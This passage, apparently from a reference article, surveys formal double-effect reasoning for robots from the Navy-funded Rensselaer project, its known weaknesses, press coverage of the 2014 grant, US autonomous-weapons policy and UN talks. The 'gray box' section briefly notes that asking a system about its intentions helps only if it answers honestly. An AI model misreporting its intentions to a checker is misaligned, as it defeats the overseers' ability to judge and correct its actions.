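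The means test gives the answers most people would expect here, but the authors called it "far from perfect". It becomes unreliable when the good and bad effects involve the same entity, as they very often do in medicine. Its verdict can then depend on how the programmers word the good effect, which it should not. For example, the robot medic's traction causes a Marine pain and also keeps the Marine alive. If the programmers write the good effect as "the Marine is alive", it disappears once the program removes every statement about the Marine, so the pain counts as a means and the test forbids the traction. If they write it as "the Marine is not dead", it may well survive the removal, because the event calculus normally treats a condition as false unless something has started it.

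Another weakness is that the checker treats two of the conditions as met when the prover fails to find a proof. It counts an action as not forbidden if the prover cannot prove that it is forbidden, and a harm as unintended if the prover cannot prove that the agent intends it. The checker can therefore approve an action it should refuse if the description of the robot is incomplete or a proof takes too long to find.

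### Reading a robot's intentions

In the trolley cases, the programmers wrote the duty to save the two people into the premises. DCEC's rule for turning duties into intentions then produced the intention that the third condition requires. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred the agent to derive the duty from more basic principles, but pointed out that experimenters also tell their human subjects to save the people. The simulation therefore tests whether the program can judge an action once it has the relevant duty, but a robot acting on its own would also need to work out that duty.

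The third condition also makes the doctrine difficult to apply to other people's robots. Suppose two self-driving cars have the same options and the same values for each outcome, but one has learned to like killing dogs. Both have to hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. Only the car that doesn't like killing dogs complies with the doctrine, although an observer would see no difference.

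Knowing how much a system values each outcome is not enough to know what it intends. Most people would value winning a million dollars highly, but few intend to win it, because they know how unlikely it is. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore set a "gray box" requirement, under which a checker must be able to establish at least what a system intends and what it is forbidden to do. A system that reveals only its inputs and actions does not meet this requirement, and asking it about its intentions helps only if it answers honestly.

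Some software meets the requirement easily. A classical planning program receives an explicit goal and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves it, so its intention is that goal. The requirement is harder to meet for systems that only maximise a reward, because they have no separate goal to inspect and often treat each state of the world as a single unit, without distinguishing its good and bad parts. The authors sketched how to break the states into parts and add goals. They also allowed for neural networks that expose the necessary information, but did not explain how to extract an intention from one.

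People may also not want robots to follow this doctrine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose it partly because it fits the judgments of untrained people. In a 2007 study by Marc Hauser and colleagues, many participants made choices in moral dilemmas that agreed with it, whatever their background. But in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), a study from the Navy project, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues gave people a dilemma of this kind whose central figure was either a human or a robot, and found that people apply different moral norms to the two. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord took this as evidence that robots need a rigorous model of the doctrine. The finding also weakens their case for the doctrine, since a principle that fits people's judgments of other people may not fit their judgments of robots.

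### Later additions

The lab soon returned to the missing fifth condition. In *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) split it into a desire that the situation were different and a belief that the agent would not act this way if the situation were different. Their program derived the first part in about 0.78 seconds and the second in about 8.4 seconds. They described the formulas as "a mere first formulation" of a complex state of mind.

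Under their rule for counterfactuals, the program tries to prove "if A had been true, B would have been true" by looking for a subset of its premises that is consistent with A and, together with A, proves B. In the worst case it has to try every subset, and 39 premises have more than 500 billion subsets.

The rule is also too permissive. Suppose the medic has applied traction and its premises include the observation that the Marine is alive. It can prove that the Marine would have died without traction by keeping the facts about the injury. It can also prove that the Marine would have lived by keeping only the observation, which is consistent with there having been no traction. The lab wanted to use counterfactuals to tell such statements apart, so the rule needs a criterion for which facts to keep.

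*Strength Factors* deals with uncertainty, which the double-effect program leaves out. It replaces plain belief with five levels of belief, from "acceptable" through "beyond reasonable doubt" to "certain". A conclusion is only as strong as the weakest belief behind it, and an agent may not combine beliefs that are more than two levels apart. An agent can therefore be certain that some ticket will win a huge lottery and presume of each ticket that it will lose, without combining these beliefs into a contradiction. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord called the system a work in progress and did not apply it to double effect. Even if they had, it would not have covered a robot's unreliable sensors, because it makes an agent certain of everything it perceives.

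The lab also found that the standard doctrine does not account for people's judgments when the agent could sacrifice itself to save others, and it extended its formal version to cover self-sacrifice. This matters especially for military robots, because commanders might well expect a machine to risk itself before it harms a person. The extension still left out the fifth condition.

*Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* describes a way for a robot to acquire moral behaviour without a handwritten duty. An agent admires another when it believes the other has done something good. After enough such occasions, it treats the other as an exemplar, looks for patterns in the exemplar's behaviour and adopts them. In the paper's only simulation, a seller has a new item and an old item and describes both truthfully. The learner generalises from this and, when somebody asks about another old item,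 says it is old. This took 3.6 seconds.

The simulation covers only the last part of the process, because the programmers told the learner that the seller was an exemplar. Somebody also has to supply the values by which an agent recognises a good action, so in effect people still write the ethics by hand, as values instead of duties. The paper leaves the source of those values and the treatment of uncertainty to future work.

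*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) objects to any fixed principle because no ethical theory is accepted widely enough for engineers to simply build it into a machine. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes double effect as one article of a constitution for a "deontological agent", stated in ordinary English and without a logical test for means.

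*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) is closer to the first two conditions of the 2017 test. It compares simulated rescue robots that follow different principles, including one that combines the value of rescuing people with a rule against entering hazardous areas. When crossing a hazard also took extra time, this robot rescued more victims than either the robot guided by value alone or the one guided by the rule, and it never broke the rule. An observer can count rescues and broken rules without knowing the robots' intentions, so this kind of check is much easier to carry out than the full doctrine.

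## The press debate over military money for moral robots

The public argument about the Navy project began with Tucker's article for Defense One. The article appeared in May 2014, the same week as a United Nations meeting in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Tucker presented the grant and the meeting as parts of one story, and so did much of the later coverage, although Rensselaer had illustrated the project with a robot medic.

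### How the story changed as it spread

Tucker wrote that the universities would "explore how to build" a sense of right and wrong into robots. Gizmodo's *The Military’s Spending Millions to Build Robots with Morals* said the money was for researchers "to build a robot that knows right from wrong", under a Pentagon programme that would "scare your socks off". TheBlaze's *Robots with morals* (2014), which drew on both articles, said the robots would have "a preprogrammed moral code". This is only half right, because although people do have to give the Rensselaer lab's software its moral principles, Bringsjord wanted robots to reason from them on the spot.

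The International Business Times strayed furthest from the facts, reporting that the grant was for exploring ways to build a robot "with a consciousness, quite like humans". Scheutz's definition of moral competence did not mention consciousness, and Bringsjord holds that no machine can be conscious.

ONR had already awarded the $7.5 million grant, but the technology site Slashdot reported that the Navy had "offered" it to university researchers. That verb makes the grant sound like a prize for whoever first builds a moral robot. *US Navy wants smart robots with morals, ethics* (Payne, 2014) repeated Slashdot's summary on the site Robohub, and the trade publication Naval Technology used the same verb.

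Most of these writers relied on Tucker's interviews, so the amount of coverage is a poor guide to how many experts took part in the debate. The quotations also changed slightly. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told Tucker that the researchers would not "end up with a moral or ethical robot". In Smithsonian magazine's *Can Killer Robots Learn to Follow the Rules of War?*, the quotation appears with the word "ever" added, which makes a doubt about one project sound more like a verdict on all such projects.

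### The case for robots that reason about ethics

Bello funded the work because robots will face moral choices whether or not anyone arms them. After a disaster, for example, a robot may have to choose whom to evacuate or treat first. Bello expected much broader use in rescue and medicine than in combat, but told Tucker that the Navy could not take "in-theater robots" (robots in a war zone) "completely off the table". Self-driving cars had become legal in several American states before researchers had worked out the ethical and legal questions, and Bello did not want the military to be equally unprepared.

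In an interview for WORLD's *Teaching U.S. military robots right from wrong*, Bello gave the more specific reason that rules of engagement and humanitarian law are explicit, but people rely on moral common sense in situations those rules don't cover.

Malle gave Stacey three civilian examples. A rescue robot hears a child and an older adult crying under earthquake rubble and has to decide which voice to follow. A cancer patient begs a medical robot for more morphine while the doctor who must approve it is out of reach. A drunk owner wants to take the wheel of a self-driving car to get a child with a seizure to hospital. Malle concluded that keeping such robots amoral "would simply be unethical". These cases support the research better than the military ones do because none of them requires a machine to fight.

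The AI researcher Steven Omohundro said the military was already building systems such as drones, missile defences and autonomous vehicles. He argued that lives and property would depend on these systems' decisions, so people needed to design those decisions carefully and know the machines' limits.

Wendell Wallach, who chaired a study group on technology and ethics at Yale, distinguished operational morality from functional morality. A robot has operational morality if its operators can foresee every situation and program a suitable response. It needs functional morality once it meets situations they could not predict, because it then has to do some ethical reasoning itself. The Navy project aimed for functional morality, which Wallach placed below full moral agency. He thought that a robot might choose better than a person because it could consider more courses of action, but added that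 it was "not clear we have an answer" to the problem.

Omohundro and Wallach both more or less assumed that robots would become more autonomous. That assumption is reasonable for rescue robots, but it is the point in dispute for weapons, since a government that never lets a machine decide whom to attack does not need one that can make that decision well.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, defended moral reasoning in weapons. He expected robots to be imperfect but more ethical than human soldiers in battle, because they would follow the rules of engagement exactly and would not act out of anger, panic or prejudice. This is an empirical claim that would need testing. Consistency can also do harm, because a robot with a badly written rule will make the same mistake every time.

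Arkin's group was already using deontic logic to translate the Geneva Conventions into constraints on a robot's actions. Some critics thought there were too many possible situations to encode. Arkin replied that a robot needs rules only for the situations it is likely to meet on its mission, plus a default for the rest. The default is a closed-world assumption, under which a program treats anything it does not know to be true as false. A robot therefore does not shoot at anything it cannot identify.

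Arkin's rule is a fairly safe default for a weapon, though it fails if the robot confidently mistakes a farmer for a soldier. It doesn't help a robot medic, whose patient may die while the robot does nothing. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's 2017 double-effect program uses nearly the opposite default, since it treats an action as not forbidden when the prover finds no proof that the action is forbidden. In a weapon, that would be much more dangerous than Arkin's rule.

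### Would a robot have to care?

Sharkey's first objection was that a robot cannot be moral without moral agency, which requires understanding others and knowing what it means to suffer. Engineers might install some ethical rules, but the robot "won't really care". It would simply follow "a human designer's idea of ethics".

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and their co-authors conceded much of this in their akrasia paper of the same month, where they reserved weakness of will in the full sense for persons. The remaining dispute was whether a robot that follows good rules without caring about anyone is good enough.

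Following rules is probably enough for the Marine with the broken leg, who needs correct traction more than sympathy. Caring matters more in situations the rules don't cover, because a medic who cares about a patient may notice a danger that nobody has listed. Bello hoped the project would help in those situations. A theorem prover can draw conclusions that its programmers did not foresee, but only from the facts and principles they have given it, so Sharkey's objection is stronger for unforeseen situations than for routine ones.

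Scheutz more or less accepted the point about the designer's ethics. In Route Fifty's *Can we delegate moral decisions to robots?*, he said the robots' ethical rules were up to "those who will deploy the robots", and he expected the rules to conform with national and international law. A robot would be able to simulate other people's ethical reasoning, to some extent, to understand why they had reached a different conclusion, but the same ethical system would always guide its own actions.

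The armed forces would therefore choose a military robot's ethics. Reason's *The Problem of Military Robot Ethics* argues that people cannot agree even on targeted killing by drones under human control, so the morality of war is "too murky and too widely disputed to install in a machine". This is a serious problem for a robot that chooses targets but a smaller one for a robot medic, since few people deny that medics should treat the wounded, although the order to deliver medicine can still conflict with that duty.

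### Could the Navy extend the method to weapons?

Sharkey called the wounded-soldier scenario "a good one", but also objected that it would be "deeply troubling" if the military extended such a system to weapons that make the decision to kill.

The lab's public statements gave some grounds for this worry. Rensselaer's version of *Teaching robots right from wrong* names Govindarajulu as working with Bringsjord on how to engineer ethics into a robot, but of the two it quotes only Bringsjord, the lab's spokesman, who talked about "every possible scenario in the world of war". The robot medic in its example works on a battlefield. In Smithsonian magazine's version of the dilemma, the robot is carrying ammunition to other soldiers when it meets the wounded one, so its errand is support for combat instead of medical work. It is unclear whether Bringsjord or the magazine changed the cargo.

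None of these articles quotes Govindarajulu, and no public statement by Govindarajulu about the debate has been found. The papers are therefore the best guide, and they deal with more than medicine. The robot in the revenge demonstration guards prisoners and has a module for self-defence. The chapter on the ethical substrate argues from the possibility that terrorists might steal NATO robots, and in it Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the ethical stack satisfactory for military use in the near term. In both cases the ethical software is meant to restrain the robot, and in neither does a robot select a human target.

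A weapon could still use the same logic. DCEC expresses duties that apply under certain conditions, and rules of engagement are largely duties of that kind. Arkin's work shows that researchers already saw deontic logic as suitable for the laws of war. It would be harder to give the robot reliable facts, such as whether the person in front of it is a combatant or has surrendered.

Research on medical robots could also make weapons more acceptable to the public, even if none of its software is used in them. Tucker suggested that proof that robots can do "moral math", even in a limited form, might reduce public anger and mistrust over armed drones. There is no public evidence that the Navy put the lab's software into a weapon, but nothing in the software's design prevents it, so any limit has to come from policy or law.

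### Whether American policy banned such weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), does not ban lethal fully autonomous robots, but the 2014 coverage that referred to this policy would have led many readers to think it did. Tucker wrote that the US military "prohibits lethal fully autonomous robots", and TheBlaze, Reason and the International Business Times repeated the claim in various forms. Smithsonian magazine wrote that a human had to "literally, call the shots".

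Under the directive, the department's ordinary approval process is enough for three uses:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles under human supervision against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they do not select people as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attacks, against equipment.

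Anything else needs approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon that selects and kills people on its own needs these approvals, but the directive does not forbid it. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the requirements of this review, except for the legal review.

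Tucker also quoted a passage from the directive about targets that no authorised operator has selected, but applied it too broadly. The passage only requires that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms be designed not to engage such targets if communications fail. The directive also excludes unarmed, unmanned platforms, so it would not have covered an unarmed robot medic.

Heather Roff, a scholar at the University of Denver, had a more accurate complaint, which Tucker took from an op-ed. Roff called the lack of oversight "disconcerting" because the decision to field an autonomous weapon does not reach the secretary of defense, let alone the president. This matches the text of the directive. Tucker, however, mistakenly added that the chairman and the two under secretaries could change the policy. They approve weapons, but the deputy secretary, Ashton Carter, signed the directive. Roff's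 concern about oversight still holds, because neither approving a weapon nor changing the policy requires a vote in Congress.

The replacement, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), keeps most of this structure:

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior approval before development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
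| Senior approval before fielding | The same three officials | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; vice chairman |
| Supervised defensive weapons that can skip the senior review | Those defending crewed bases and vehicles, if they do not target people | Much the same, plus those defending deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels; equipment targets only |
| Unarmed platforms | Not covered | Not covered |
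| Ban on lethal autonomous weapons | None | None |

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who briefed reporters on the new version, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Breaking Defense also quoted him as saying that it does not cover science and technology research, which would seem to include a university project like the Navy's.

Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for leaving this phrase as ambiguous as before. Under the newer version, the relevant personnel should also be able to audit and explain the technology. A robot that acts on logical proofs could help meet this standard, which makes the Navy project's methods more relevant to weapons than the medical examples suggested.

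The journalists of 2014 were not the only people to misunderstand the directive. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that even military leaders often misunderstood it. In 2021, an army colonel who worked on defences against drones said that the policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an attack, which CSIS called wrong. In 2026, a defence official repeated much of the colonel's claim to reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

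The directive may have changed again since then. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The update was still pending in late July, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for revising the existing definitions instead of starting over.

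A Senate committee meanwhile took up a concern similar to Roff's. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write the requirement of appropriate human judgment into law. The Pentagon could then no longer drop the requirement by rewriting its own directive, although the bill would not clarify what the phrase means.

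### The talks in Geneva since 2014

In April 2013, a year before the Navy grant, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in a report that states were likely to seek lethal autonomous robots for targeted killing. He called for an international moratorium, which would pause development without settling whether a permanent ban should follow. Arkin opposed a ban but was open to a moratorium until researchers could find out whether robots can master the rules of war, so his position on the immediate step was close to Heyns's.

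Arkin and Sharkey debated at the Geneva meeting in May 2014. At the meeting, Human Rights Watch and officials from a handful of states, including Pakistan, Egypt, Cuba and the Vatican, called for an outright ban. Most governments, especially those with the most advanced robots, did not.

That division persisted in December 2021, when governments agreed only to keep talking, although the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted treaty negotiations to begin, according to Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). The UN General Assembly then tried to speed up progress from outside those talks by calling for additional informal talks in New York in 2025, as Klare reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024). An expert group in Geneva finished three years of work on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer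 Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the group's final report as heavily watered down, but counts a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed such negotiations before the next conference, in November. They wanted rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. A robot's moral competence would not meet a requirement of human control.

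The proposal failed, and on 21 November 2026 governments instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the talks take place under a weapons convention whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can also block the accord in 2028.
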